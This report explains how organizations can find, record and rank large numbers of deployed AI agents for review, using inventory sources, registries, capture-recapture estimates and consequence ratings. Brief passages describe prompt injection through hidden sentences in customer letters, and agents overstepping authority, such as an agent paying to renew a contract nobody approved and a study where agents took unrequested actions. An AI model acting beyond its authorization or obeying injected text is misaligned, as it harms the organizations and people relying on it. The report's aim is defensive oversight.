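# Triage methods for auditing large inventories of deployed AI agents

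## Why large agent inventories need triage

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, such as a database search, a mail account or a payment service. A person sets a task in plain language. The model picks a tool, sends it a request, reads the result and picks the next tool, repeating this until it treats the task as finished or someone steps in. An agent is deployed once an organization uses it for real work.

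Triage of agents means deciding which ones to review first, and how deeply, when an organization cannot review them all. It starts from an inventory, which lists the organization's deployed agents and the facts it has recorded about each. Each entry is usually an agent workflow, meaning one deployed use of one or more agents for a defined job. Listing jobs is more practical than listing individual agents because a job may take several agents and usually has an owner who can answer questions about it.

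### How an agent differs from a fixed program

A conventional program follows a path its developers set in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, shows how an agent differs, using the example of a company that processes invoices and relies on a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. An employee would recognize renewal as a new commitment and refer the question to a superior. A conventional payment program would stop, because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing helps it finish the invoices, and try to pay. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment would pass every individual check, even though nobody authorized the agent to enter a contract. A reviewer who has only a list of an agent's permitted actions therefore knows only part of what the agent might do with them.

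Agents also hand work to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ServiceNow's orchestrator, an agent that coordinates several specialized agents across a company's departments. When one agent acts on another's output, a mistake can surface far from the agent that made it.

An agent that passed review in March can behave differently in June because a supplier changed its model or tools, even if nobody at the organization has touched it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Seventeen of the 20 teams relied on proprietary models. They had fitted their prompts and tests to a particular model's behavior, so a newer model could break the workflow, and one team kept an old model running beside its replacement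 for that reason. Tools can change too. OpenAI warns that after an update, a connector that now only reads data may also be able to change it.

Agents vary in how much freedom they have. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and more than nine in ten served human users rather than other software. The data come from April to November 2025, and the researchers caution against reading them as fixed rates. Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026) reports that, within the company, less technical employees can build only agents that retrieve information, while software engineers can build ones that take action and automate whole workflows. This variation makes triage worth doing, because the order of review would hardly matter if every agent were equally dangerous.

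### What a review of one agent involves

A review is a structured examination of one agent's purpose, access, behaviour and safeguards. "Audit" means the same thing, except where a law defines the term differently. A review covers the whole deployed system as well as the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, with permissions, memory, retrieval and review screens around the model, and that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in that system. A supplier's test scores for the model are therefore not enough to establish whether a particular deployment is safe.

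OpenAI's guide contains most of the steps for reviewing an agent. For an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies, the reviewer finds the accountable owner and establishes what the agent is for, then lists the data and systems it can reach, the credentials it uses and the outside destinations it can write to. The reviewer then asks who else can influence the agent. A customer's letter is untrusted text, and a sentence hidden in it may steer the model as effectively as a user's instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

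The reviewer then looks for what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another independent decision is needed. Having an employee approve every outgoing reply limits what the agent can send that way, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading sensitive records or prevent those records from leaving by another permitted route.

The reviewer then tests the controls by planting malicious instructions in otherwise useful documents. Staff also practise shutting the agent down. They have to both end its tasks and revoke its credentials, because ending a task may leave another service with a valid access token, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. The reviewer may have few earlier test results to draw on. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed systems depended mainly on human evaluation and that three-quarters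 of teams used expert feedback or side-by-side trials instead of formal benchmarks.

### How many agents organizations run

Published counts of agents per organization range from about a dozen to half a million, and much of the gap comes from people defining "agent" differently.

Surveys of IT managers give estimates at the low end. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,050 IT leaders in October and November 2025 for Salesforce, which sells agents, and found an average of 12 agents per enterprise, according to Claw Times. Techzine gives the same average for organizations with more than 1,000 employees. Jitterbit, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers and reports an average of 28 among businesses that had deployed any. An organization with 12 or even 28 agents can review all of them.

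Microsoft counted more than 500,000 agents inside the company in March 2026, according to its announcement *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. The count came from Agent 365, a product due to go on sale that May, which includes a registry where people or other agents can look up agents. The announcement also reports that the agents produced more than 65,000 responses a day. That is about one response for every eight agents, so most of them must produce no response on a typical day. A stricter definition of an agent would exclude many of them. One survey, described in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, counted only systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which would probably exclude an assistant that only looks things up in a document library.

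Two further figures come from companies that sell tools for controlling agents, and both need care:

- Zenity reports more than 150,000 "resources tied to agents and automations" at very large financial firms among the organizations it has observed. That total includes things other than agents. Its figure for large pharmaceutical companies is narrower: over 2,000 shared agents, 82% of them the work of people who are not professional developers.
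- Gravitee (2026) estimates, from a survey of 750 technology executives, that large US and British firms have deployed 3 million agents and leave 47% of them without active monitoring. It then speaks of more than 1.5 million ungoverned agents, although 47% of 3 million is about 1.4 million.

Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to IT executives, predicts that an average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The 2025 figure resembles those from surveys of IT managers, while the 2028 figure resembles Microsoft's count of all the agents its employees have built, so some of this ten-thousandfold rise may come from a change in what gets counted. An increase is believable, but the predicted number is a poor basis for planning a review team.

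### How few keep a complete list

Many organizations lack an up-to-date list of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of organizations keep a real-time registry or inventory of their agents, and 32% have records that lag behind. Another 32% plan to build a list within a year, and 8% have none. Strata, which sells identity management software, commissioned the survey.

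Enterprise Management Associates, an analyst firm, asked 202 technology and security leaders similar questions and found that 47% lacked a reliable inventory (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). This survey's sponsor, Cequence, also had a commercial interest in the findings because it sells software that protects applications and agents. The survey covered only organizations with 1,000 or more employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents.

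Sponsors like these gain from alarming results, and neither survey checked respondents' answers against their actual systems. Still, the two results are reasonably consistent, with roughly half of organizations lacking a list they could rank. That is plausible given how agents are created. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies run agents built with low-code and no-code tools, often without central oversight. Even when software gathers the data automatically, Microsoft's own IT department has to validate its list and resolve discrepancies with product teams, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Triage can only rank the agents in an inventory, so finding unlisted agents is a separate task.

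### The arithmetic of review hours

Consider an invented insurer with 400 agent workflows, all of them on its list. Assume that a full review takes 16 hours, or two working days. One pass through the inventory then costs

400 × 16 = 6,400 hours.

The insurer has two reviewers. Each can spend 800 hours a year on reviews, about half of a working year, because the rest goes to following up on repairs and other duties. Their combined 1,600 hours are enough for 100 reviews, so one pass through the inventory takes four years, during which suppliers will have replaced the underlying models several times. If the insurer adds 100 workflows a year, reviewing those takes all the available hours and the team never reaches the backlog.

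The insurer's team could review all 400 workflows in a year by cutting each review to four hours, but that would leave no time for a second look and little for realistic testing. The insurer could instead hire six more reviewers, which might be worth the money for a company that pays claims by machine. Hiring does not scale to much larger inventories, though. At 16 hours each, reviewing Microsoft's half a million agents would take 8 million hours, or a year's work for 10,000 reviewers at the insurer's pace.

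Automation is the more serious alternative. Software can collect permissions and usage records far faster than a person can, and it may take over part of the testing. Microsoft's practice suggests that such automation ends up performing triage. Redmond Channel Partner reports that manual reviews are impractical at Microsoft's scale, so the company uses rules, scripts and dashboards to prioritize agents by their permissions, connectors and usage patterns. Administrators still decide what to do about the agents these tools flag.

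Reviewing workflows in a good order can uncover many more faults in the same time. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 400 workflows have a serious fault, and a full review always finds a fault that is present. If the team picks its 100 first-year reviews at random, it will find five of the 20 on average. With a perfect ranking, it would find all 20 in the same 1,600 hours. A real ranking will probably give a result between these two, though one based on the wrong facts could do worse than random selection.

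### Three rankings

Ranking by consequence prioritizes the agents that would do the most harm if they did their job wrong or someone misused them. Ranking by privilege prioritizes the agents that can trigger the most powerful operations, either directly or through credentials and tools they can reach. Ranking by dependency prioritizes the agents that the most other agents and processes rely on, directly or indirectly.

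Practitioners already combine these factors, though they don't always distinguish them. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs sets priorities by what an agent can affect, which of its actions can complete without another decision point, and how hard the effects are to reverse. These criteria mix consequence with privilege. In Microsoft's scheme, permissions and connectors measure privilege, and usage patterns give some indication of how much people rely on an agent. Neither scheme measures how many other agents use an agent's output.

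### Seven agents at the insurer

Seven of the invented insurer's 400 workflows have a description. Each contains one agent.

| Agent | What it does | Which of the seven it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Turns claim letters into records | Fraud flagger, claims payer, denial recommender |
| Fraud flagger | Flags claims that may be fraudulent | Claims payer, denial recommender |
| Claims payer | Pays claims | None |
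| Denial recommender | Recommends denying claims; an employee signs off its advice | None |
| IT support agent | Handles IT support, with administrator rights over the staff directory | None |
| Meeting assistant | Reads files and sends mail | None |
| Copywriter | Writes copy | None |

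## Building an inventory that can be ranked

The table of the insurer's seven agents lists each agent's job and the agents it feeds. It shows that three agents rely directly on the mail reader, but a reviewer can't use it to rank all seven because it leaves out how many people each agent affects and which accounts it can use. Someone has to find all 400 workflows and then collect those facts for each one.

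### Where to look for agents

No single system lists every agent, so a search has to combine several kinds of records. One is the OAuth grant, which a user gives to let one application act on their account in another without sharing a password.

| Source | Agents it reveals | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity directory | Those with an identity of their own | Those running under an employee's login or a shared account |
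| OAuth grants | Those that employees have connected to mail, files or calendars | Those using a password or access key |
| Cloud and low-code platforms | Those built on the platform | Those built anywhere else |
| Network logs | Those sending traffic from the company's network to a model provider | Those running entirely inside a supplier's service |
| Code repositories | Those whose code calls a model or defines tools for one | Those built without code |
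| Expense records | Those with a separate subscription or usage bill | Free ones, and those bundled into an existing licence |

Several of these sources also produce false alarms. Network traffic to a model provider may come from an employee using a chatbot, and agent code in a repository may belong to an experiment that nobody deployed.

Even within one supplier's products, the agent count depends on which screen an administrator opens. Microsoft's identity directory, Entra, shows only agents with an Entra identity, while Microsoft's Agent 365 registry also lists agents without one. A preview feature lets Agent 365 import agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, but an administrator has to connect each environment separately. For Bedrock, Microsoft asks for credentials that can invoke and delete agents as well as list them, so the insurer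 should review the import connection too.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, takes a similar approach. It can automatically detect agents across all of an organization's accounts, provided they run on its AgentCore platform or connect through AgentCore's gateways (AWS, 2026). HKU SPACE's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, a reprint of AWS's launch post, explains that detected agents enter the registry as drafts for someone to approve. The post presents this as a way to avoid shadow agents, which staff deploy without telling IT or security. However, an agent that runs on an employee's laptop, outside AgentCore, would stay hidden.

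*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna et al., 2026) proposes searching the records that developers already keep to find errors and track costs. Many teams send a trace of each model call to a monitoring service such as LangSmith or Datadog. Software would scan those traces and register any AI system missing from the inventory, without reading prompts or source code. This takes little extra work where monitoring already exists. But the search may miss an agent that a team built over a weekend without setting up monitoring, which is the kind of agent it is meant to find.

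### Agents whose creator has left

An agent can keep running after its creator leaves the company. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Inventory* (2026) calls an agent orphaned when its creator's account is disabled but the agent still runs with the credentials it inherited. Obsidian, which sells software for finding such agents, says the platforms' own tools cannot reveal them.

For agents with an Entra identity, the directory shows whether the accounts of their owners and sponsors are disabled. Rencore, a software vendor, uses it to count, for each agent template, the owners and sponsors with disabled accounts. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, owners handle the technical configuration, while sponsors are accountable for the agent's purpose, its lifecycle and reviews of its access. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every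 agent identity but leaves owners optional. It also offers workflows that reassign sponsors automatically.

A new sponsor may know nothing about the agent, so the inventory should record when the sponsor last confirmed what it does. The test also misses employees who have moved to another department. Their accounts still work, but they may no longer be watching the agent. An annual message asking each owner to confirm the entry would catch many of these cases.

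### What IT asset management contributes

IT departments have long kept inventories of computers and software, and the standards for those inventories apply fairly well to AI agents. Control CM-8 in Special Publication 800-53, the catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for an inventory that accurately reflects the system, includes every component and counts none twice. The organization decides how much detail it needs for tracking and reporting, and how often to update the list. Optional enhancements include detecting unauthorized components automatically and recording the names or roles of the people accountable for each component in the inventory.

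Double counting is a problem in agent inventories. Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory* explains that an agent built in Foundry, the company's development platform, and published to Microsoft 365 users appears in both the security dashboard and Foundry's own list. Adding the two totals counts that agent twice.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, focuses more on what happens after discovery. Version 8 of its controls asks organizations to review their inventories of devices (Control 1) and software (Control 2) at least twice a year, deal with unauthorized devices weekly, and check monthly that staff have either removed unauthorized software or documented an exception. The insurer could apply the monthly rule to agents by giving each newly found agent an owner and a record within a month or switching it off.

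A third contribution is the configuration management database, which records both items and the relations between them. It might show that a program runs on a certain server and that a monthly report depends on the program. For the insurer's seven agents, the database would hold seven items and five links, three from the mail reader and two from the fraud flagger. A spreadsheet with one row per agent tends to lose those links, which the dependency ranking requires.

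Asset-management tools carry over to AI agents less well than the standards do. They often scan devices for installed programs. An employee can build an agent in a web browser without installing anything, so the scan may find only the browser.

### What the main registries record

A registry can supply part of the record if it has the right fields and someone reliable has filled them in. Most registries exist to help developers, or other agents, find something to call, so their entries describe skills and addresses in detail but include little about possible harm.

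| Design | What it describes | Fields that help triage | Who vouches for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Public tool servers | Publisher, version, package or address | The publisher, whose account or domain the registry verifies |
| A2A Agent Cards | Agents that other agents can call | Skills, version, sometimes the provider | Whoever publishes the card, sometimes with a signature |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID, with Agent 365 | An organization's agents | Owner or managing application, identity, platform of origin, date of last change | Whoever registers the agent |
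| AWS Agent Registry (AgentCore) | Agents, tool servers and skills | Version, approval status, custom fields | The publisher, usually with a curator's approval |
| AGNTCY directory | Agents across many organizations | Skills; required models, tools and data sources | The producer, by signature |
| NANDA Index | Agents across many organizations | Capabilities and permissions | Whoever issues the signed credentials |

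*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares all of these except AWS's on security, authentication, scalability and maintenance. Several co-authors work at Cisco, which started AGNTCY, or at MIT, where NANDA began. These criteria are of little use for triage, which depends on what an entry contains and whether anyone has checked it.

The MCP Registry lists tool servers, so it can identify a public server that an agent uses but not the agent itself. It excludes private servers and, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to marketplaces that reuse the entries. A verified name establishes who published a server but not whether the server is safe.

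In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card describing itself. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the card's fields, lists skills as required and the provider and signature as optional. The card's security fields cover how a caller logs in to the agent, but ranking agents by privilege requires knowing which systems the agent itself can log in to. If a card is signed, software can check the signature with the signer's key, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, though the description may have been wrong from the start.

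Microsoft requires a display name and either an owner or a managing application for each Agent 365 registration. The form has no dedicated field for the agent's access, autonomy level or last review. But it can store the agent's Entra identity, which an administrator can use to look up the agent's permissions in the directory.

AWS's standard fields include less information about who is responsible for an agent. *RegistryRecordSummary*, AWS's reference for the data the registry returns about each entry, makes the description optional and has no owner field. A Southwest Airlines executive quoted by InfoQ (2026) says that every agent in the registry carries standardized ownership metadata, so customers presumably add it themselves through tags or custom fields. Approval also means different things in different companies. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* describes a curator who checks each entry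 against the organization's standards, but an administrator can turn on automatic approval instead.

AGNTCY comes closest to providing the data for a dependency ranking, because its entries can list the models, tools and data sources an agent requires. NANDA's signed credentials could let someone other than the builder confirm a permission. Neither helps much with an agent that an employee built for one department and never published.

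The registries are still changing. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), a notice dated 1 May, gave administrators until 15 June to re-register agents from an older system. The insurer would do better to keep its triage records in its own database and import what it can from the registries.

### The minimum record

Two research designs come closer to a record that reviewers could rank. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every registry entry declare the agent's capabilities, permissions and dependencies in a form software can check. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) adds the model, the tools and the date of the last evaluation to AWS's record. Both are prototypes, and neither records the people an agent affects, which reviewers need to know to rank agents by consequence.

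The record below adds what is missing. The entries are for the insurer's claims payer.

| Field | Example entry | Ranking that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims payments | None, but reviewers need someone to ask |
| Purpose | Pays claims | Consequence |
| People affected | Policyholders who have made a claim | Consequence |
| Tools and credentials | Payment system and claims database, through its own service account | Privilege; dependency, where agents share a tool |
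| Autonomy level | Pays without an employee approving each payment | Consequence and privilege |
| Inputs from outsiders | Claim letters, by way of the mail reader | Consequence and privilege |
| Upstream and downstream links | Receives from the mail reader and fraud flagger; feeds no other agent | Dependency |
| Model version | Supplier's name and exact version | Dependency |
| Last review | None yet | None, but needed for scheduling |

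The credentials entry should name the account the agent uses as well as the systems it connects to. Obsidian gives the example of an agent that a Salesforce administrator built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. If the agent uses its creator's credentials, an employee with no Salesforce access can get customer data from it. An entry that said only "connects to Salesforce" would not distinguish this agent from one that checks each user's own rights.

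Each entry also needs a date and a source, such as the owner's statement, a directory export or observed activity. Reviewers can then investigate specific disagreements between sources, such as when an owner describes an agent as read-only but the directory shows that it has write permission.

Software can fill in many of the technical fields, but someone who knows the job has to supply the purpose and the people affected. If that takes half an hour per workflow, the insurer's 400 records would take 200 hours. The owners would do most of that work, so the two reviewers would still have most of their 1,600 hours.

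### When copies count as one agent

Many agents are copies of a template. In Microsoft's directory, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials for the agent identities made from it, and those identities also share the permissions granted to the blueprint. If the insurer gives 900 employees separate copies of its meeting assistant, the directory may show 900 identities. Listing each one would more than triple the inventory without giving reviewers 900 different things to examine.

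A workable rule is to keep one record for all copies of an agent that share a purpose, owner, tools, credentials and level of autonomy, and to note the number of copies, because a fault in the template affects all of them. A copy needs its own record once any of these attributes changes. For example, if the personnel department adapted the mail reader to sort job applications, the new agent would affect different people and need a separate record, with a link to the shared template.

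The choice of unit can greatly change an inventory's count. In their demonstration, Kang and Wang registered six agents, all versions of a human-resources assistant, using three models deployed in two ways. An inventory organized by job could instead list one workflow with six variants. It would still have to keep the variants' test results separate, because the versions built on one of the models did much worse in longer conversations.

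### Estimating how many agents are missing

Once the insurer has a consistent unit, it can use capture-recapture to estimate how many workflows its searches have missed. The method comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that, while building its list, the insurer finds 300 workflows in its identity directory and 240 in its network logs, with 180 in both. The two sources together contain 300 + 240 − 180 = 360 different workflows. The directory includes 180 of the 240 found in the logs, or 75%. If it also includes 75% of all workflows, the total is

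300 × 240 / 180 = 400.

About 40 workflows are therefore missing from both sources. Chance alone would give this total a 95% range of roughly 381 to 418.

The larger uncertainty lies in the assumption that the sources are independent, meaning that an agent's presence in one makes it no more or less likely to appear in the other. Agents that IT builds usually have a proper identity and run on the company network, so both sources tend to find them. Agents that other staff build may escape both. A company with 600 workflows could produce exactly the same counts:

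| Built by | Actual number | In directory | In network logs | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT department | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| Other staff | 400 | 120 | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 240 | 180 |

The formula would again give 400, but this company has 240 undiscovered workflows instead of 40. Estimating each group separately corrects the error here, since 180 × 180 / 162 = 200 and 120 × 60 / 18 = 400, for a total of 600. In practice nobody knows which grouping will remove the dependence, so it is worth trying several. A third source also helps, because analysts can then test whether some pairs of sources overlap more than independent sources would.

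Errors can also push the estimate up. Two sources that cover different platforms will barely overlap, so the formula will give a huge total. Poor matching also inflates the estimate, which rises from 400 to 480 if staff fail to recognize 30 of the 180 shared workflows because the names differ. The estimate leaves out any agent that neither source could detect, such as one running on an employee's home computer. When the sources overlap because well-managed agents leave more records, as is common, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

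Suppose the insurer repeats the estimate by type of builder, still gets about 400, and then finds the last 40 workflows through code repositories and expense records. It now has the full list of 400.

### Scoring a blank field

Many records will have gaps, and a spreadsheet formula may treat an empty cell as zero. An agent with no recorded credentials might have administrator rights, yet it would rank below one with read-only access to a single folder. Owners would also learn that they can avoid review by leaving the form unfinished.

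The insurer should instead give an unknown field the highest value it could plausibly have until someone checks. If the meeting assistant's record doesn't show whether it can read only its user's documents or every document in the company, its privilege score should assume it can read them all. A blank field is often a warning too, because agents that skipped approval are more likely to lack an owner or a stated purpose. Pautsch and colleagues similarly want software to flag agents with too little evidence as well as those with too much access.

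An agent whose priority is raised does not necessarily need a full review. If 60 of the insurer's records don't list the agent's credentials, reviewing all 60 agents would take 960 hours. Looking up the missing credentials would take half an hour per agent, or 30 hours in total, and most of the agents would probably then drop back down the list. Agents whose owners cannot or will not answer keep their high scores.

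Giving a blank field the maximum score doesn't help rank agents when the field is blank for all of them. Microsoft's registration form, for example, has no field for access, so every agent imported from it would get the same maximum score for access. The remedy is to fill the field in bulk from the directory before ranking. The record also needs separate entries for "none" and "not known". Otherwise, a blank in the copywriter's list of agents it feeds could mean either that its owner checked and found none or that nobody asked.

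## Ranking by consequence

Ranking by consequence rates agents by how much harm they could do, regardless of how likely that harm is. A reliable agent and an unreliable one with the same job get the same rating, because nobody knows which one is reliable until after the review.

Governments have rated ordinary computer systems this way for two decades. Three of their procedures can be applied to agents, though each needs some adjustment.

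### Rating three kinds of loss

US federal agencies categorize their systems under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). An official considers three possible losses. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches someone who shouldn't have it, integrity when someone changes or destroys information without authority, and availability when people can't use the system. The official rates each loss low if its effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. For example, a loss is moderate if the organization could still do its main jobs but much less well, and high if it could no longer do one of them.

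Most systems hold several kinds of information, so the official rates each kind and keeps the highest rating for each of the three losses, which the standard calls the high water mark. One of NIST's examples is a power plant's control system, which holds sensor readings and routine office records. Leaked sensor readings would do no harm, but false or missing ones could be disastrous, so the system rates low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because a leak could expose how the system works. FIPS 199 produces three ratings, and a companion standard, FIPS 200, reduces them to one by taking the highest, so the control system counts as high.

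The insurer's claims payer might rate moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability, which makes it high overall. The definitions fit agents imperfectly, though. Integrity covers unauthorized changes, but an agent that underpays a claim is acting within its authority, so the insurer would have to count errors as well. The standard also rates the information in a system and assumes, for simplicity, that this rating covers the programs that process it. That assumption is weak for an agent, which may hold little information but be able to do a great deal.

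Three levels are also too few for a long list. If 150 of its 400 workflows rate high, the insurer cannot use the rule to choose which 100 to review this year.

### How long a job can go undone

Business impact analysis expresses consequences in hours and costs instead of levels. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* divides it into three steps. Planners first identify the processes a system supports and how long the organization could manage without them. They then list what it would take to restart those processes, and finally decide what to restore first.

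The main figure is the maximum tolerable downtime, the longest outage of a process that its owner will accept. The recovery time objective, which applies to a component such as a server or an agent, is normally shorter because staff need time to catch up afterwards. If the insurer can go 48 hours without paying claims, and clearing the backlog takes 12, the claims payer has to be running again within 36. A third figure, the recovery point objective, is how much recent data the organization can accept losing. In the guide's sample analysis, which uses invented numbers, an invoicing process that affects more than 1,000 staff can wait 72 hours, while a report whose absence would attract press attention can wait only 30.

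An agent's errors usually can cause more harm than an outage. If an insurer's agent for recommending claim denials stops, employees notice the same morning and assess the claims themselves. But if it wrongly recommends denying ten valid claims a day and nobody spots the pattern for 60 days, as many as 600 policyholders may lose money they were owed.

*Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to this kind of failure. Its analysis includes leaked data, incorrect data and systems that keep working at a reduced level. Analysts assume the worst case, such as a shop's website failing on its busiest day, and leave probability for a later stage. Quinn and colleagues also note that harm can depend on how long a loss lasts. They value consistency above precision, which suits triage because a ranking needs only the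 right order. The drawback is the time it takes to agree figures with managers for every process.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions add risk points, and another 41 award up to 77 points for consultation and safeguards.

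| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points (62 of 77) deducts 15% from its risk points. Otherwise the risk points are unchanged. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Scores of up to 25% are Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% Level II (moderate), up to 75% Level III (high), and anything higher is Level IV (very high).

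Suppose the denial recommender scores 96 of 169 risk points, or 57%, which puts it at Level III. If it also has 62 safeguard points, a deduction lowers its risk score to 81.6, or 48%, which is Level II. With one fewer safeguard point, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. The insurer should ignore the deduction for triage, because the owner's account of the safeguards is one of the things a review has to test.

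The impact questions cover how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. FIPS 199 considers neither separately. But the data questions carry slightly more points than the impact questions, and because the score is a sum, several minor answers can outweigh one serious one. The tool's rule for missing answers also works against triage, because anyone who doesn't know an answer selects the lowest-scoring option, whereas the insurer gives an unknown field its highest plausible value.

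The questionnaire is open source, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page invites organizations outside government to use it. Completing it for all 400 workflows, at two hours each, would take the insurer 800 hours, as much time as one of its reviewers has in a year. The questionnaire makes more sense as a second check on agents whose ratings are disputed.

### Four parts of a consequence

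All these procedures combine four features of harm that are easier to judge separately: how badly one mistake hurts one person (severity), how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how long the mistake goes unnoticed.

| | Denial recommender | Claims payer | Copywriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A policyholder goes without money for a repair or treatment | A policyholder gets too little, or the insurer pays too much | A reader sees an inaccurate sentence |
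| People affected | Those whose claims it assesses | Those whose claims it pays | Everyone who reads the copy |
| Reversibility | Poor, if treatment came too late | Good for underpayments, worse for overpayments | Good |
| Time to detection | Months, if policyholders don't appeal | Days or weeks, through complaints and account checks | Days |

One simple method is to rate each part from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. In a well-known version from the car industry, engineers rank each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and the chance that later tests will detect it. They multiply the three ranks to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 (*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, 2005).

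Such ranks are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Quality Digest explains that even adding them requires the step from 1 to 2 to equal the step from 2 to 3. Multiplying them also requires a true zero.

The ranking can come out in the wrong order. Suppose the insurer rates the loss per person from 1 (about $10) to 5 (about $100,000), and the number of people affected from 1 (about ten people) upwards. Each step on either scale is ten times the last.

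| | Loss per person | People | Product of ratings | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $100,000 (rated 5) | 10 (rated 1) | 5 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent B | $1,000 (rated 3) | 100 (rated 2) | 6 | $100,000 |

Agent B ranks first although it does a tenth of the damage. If the insurer relabels its five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, keeping their order, agent A scores 16 and agent B scores 8. This reverses the ranking, though nothing about either agent has changed. Adding the original ratings would give the right order here, with 6 for agent A and 5 for agent B, but only because both scales rise by the same multiple at each level, which is true of few rating forms.

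Krisper (2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. One is range compression, where a single level covers very different quantities, so that "more than 10,000 people" could mean 11,000 or 5 million. Krisper would replace these scales with fully quantitative estimates. The insurer can do that for its claims agents, since it knows how many claims they handle and what the claims are worth, but it would struggle to quantify the harm from a leaked medical file.

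Where there are no figures, it is safer to use operations that depend only on order, such as taking the highest rating. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe how their audit firm, Eticas, does this with test results. Their example uses published results for an early version of GPT-4, which revealed personal data in 0%, 51% or 84% of trials depending on how hard the tester pushed. Those rates correspond to severities of 1, 4 and 5. Eticas bases the model's grade on the 5, whereas an average would have hidden how badly the protection failed under pressure. The firm also adds a flag to show that the problem was widespread.

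Taking the highest rating works only when the ratings use the same scale. If the insurer took the highest of the four parts in the table above, the copywriter could rank first just because its web page is popular. The insurer should instead give each possible failure of an agent a single rating that considers all four parts together, then use the agent's worst rating. Written descriptions of the ratings help owners apply them consistently. A 5 could mean serious harm to individuals that is hard to undo or likely to go unnoticed, and a 1 could mean a mistake that someone would correct at almost no cost.

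### Ranking the seven agents

The owners of the insurer's seven agents give these ratings.

| Agent | Worst failure the owner named | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Denial recommender | A policyholder wrongly loses a payout | 5 |
| Claims payer | Payments are wrong until someone notices | 4 |
| Fraud flagger | A valid claim is late | 2 |
| IT support agent | An employee waits for a new password | 2 |
| Meeting assistant | A colleague receives the wrong file | 2 |
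| Mail reader | A record contains a typing error | 1 |
| Copywriter | A web page contains an awkward sentence | 1 |

The insurer has time for two reviews, so it picks the denial recommender and the claims payer. This is a sensible choice, though someone working from a list of technical permissions might not have picked the recommender, since it only gives advice. If the insurer had time for a third review, the rule would leave three agents tied for it.

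The recommender's owner could argue for a lower rating because an employee signs off its advice, but some evidence suggests that sign-off should not lower the rating much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Claims staff are trained and their decisions have real effects, so their approval rate may be much lower, but the insurer would have to measure it before relying on it.

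### What the owners' ratings miss

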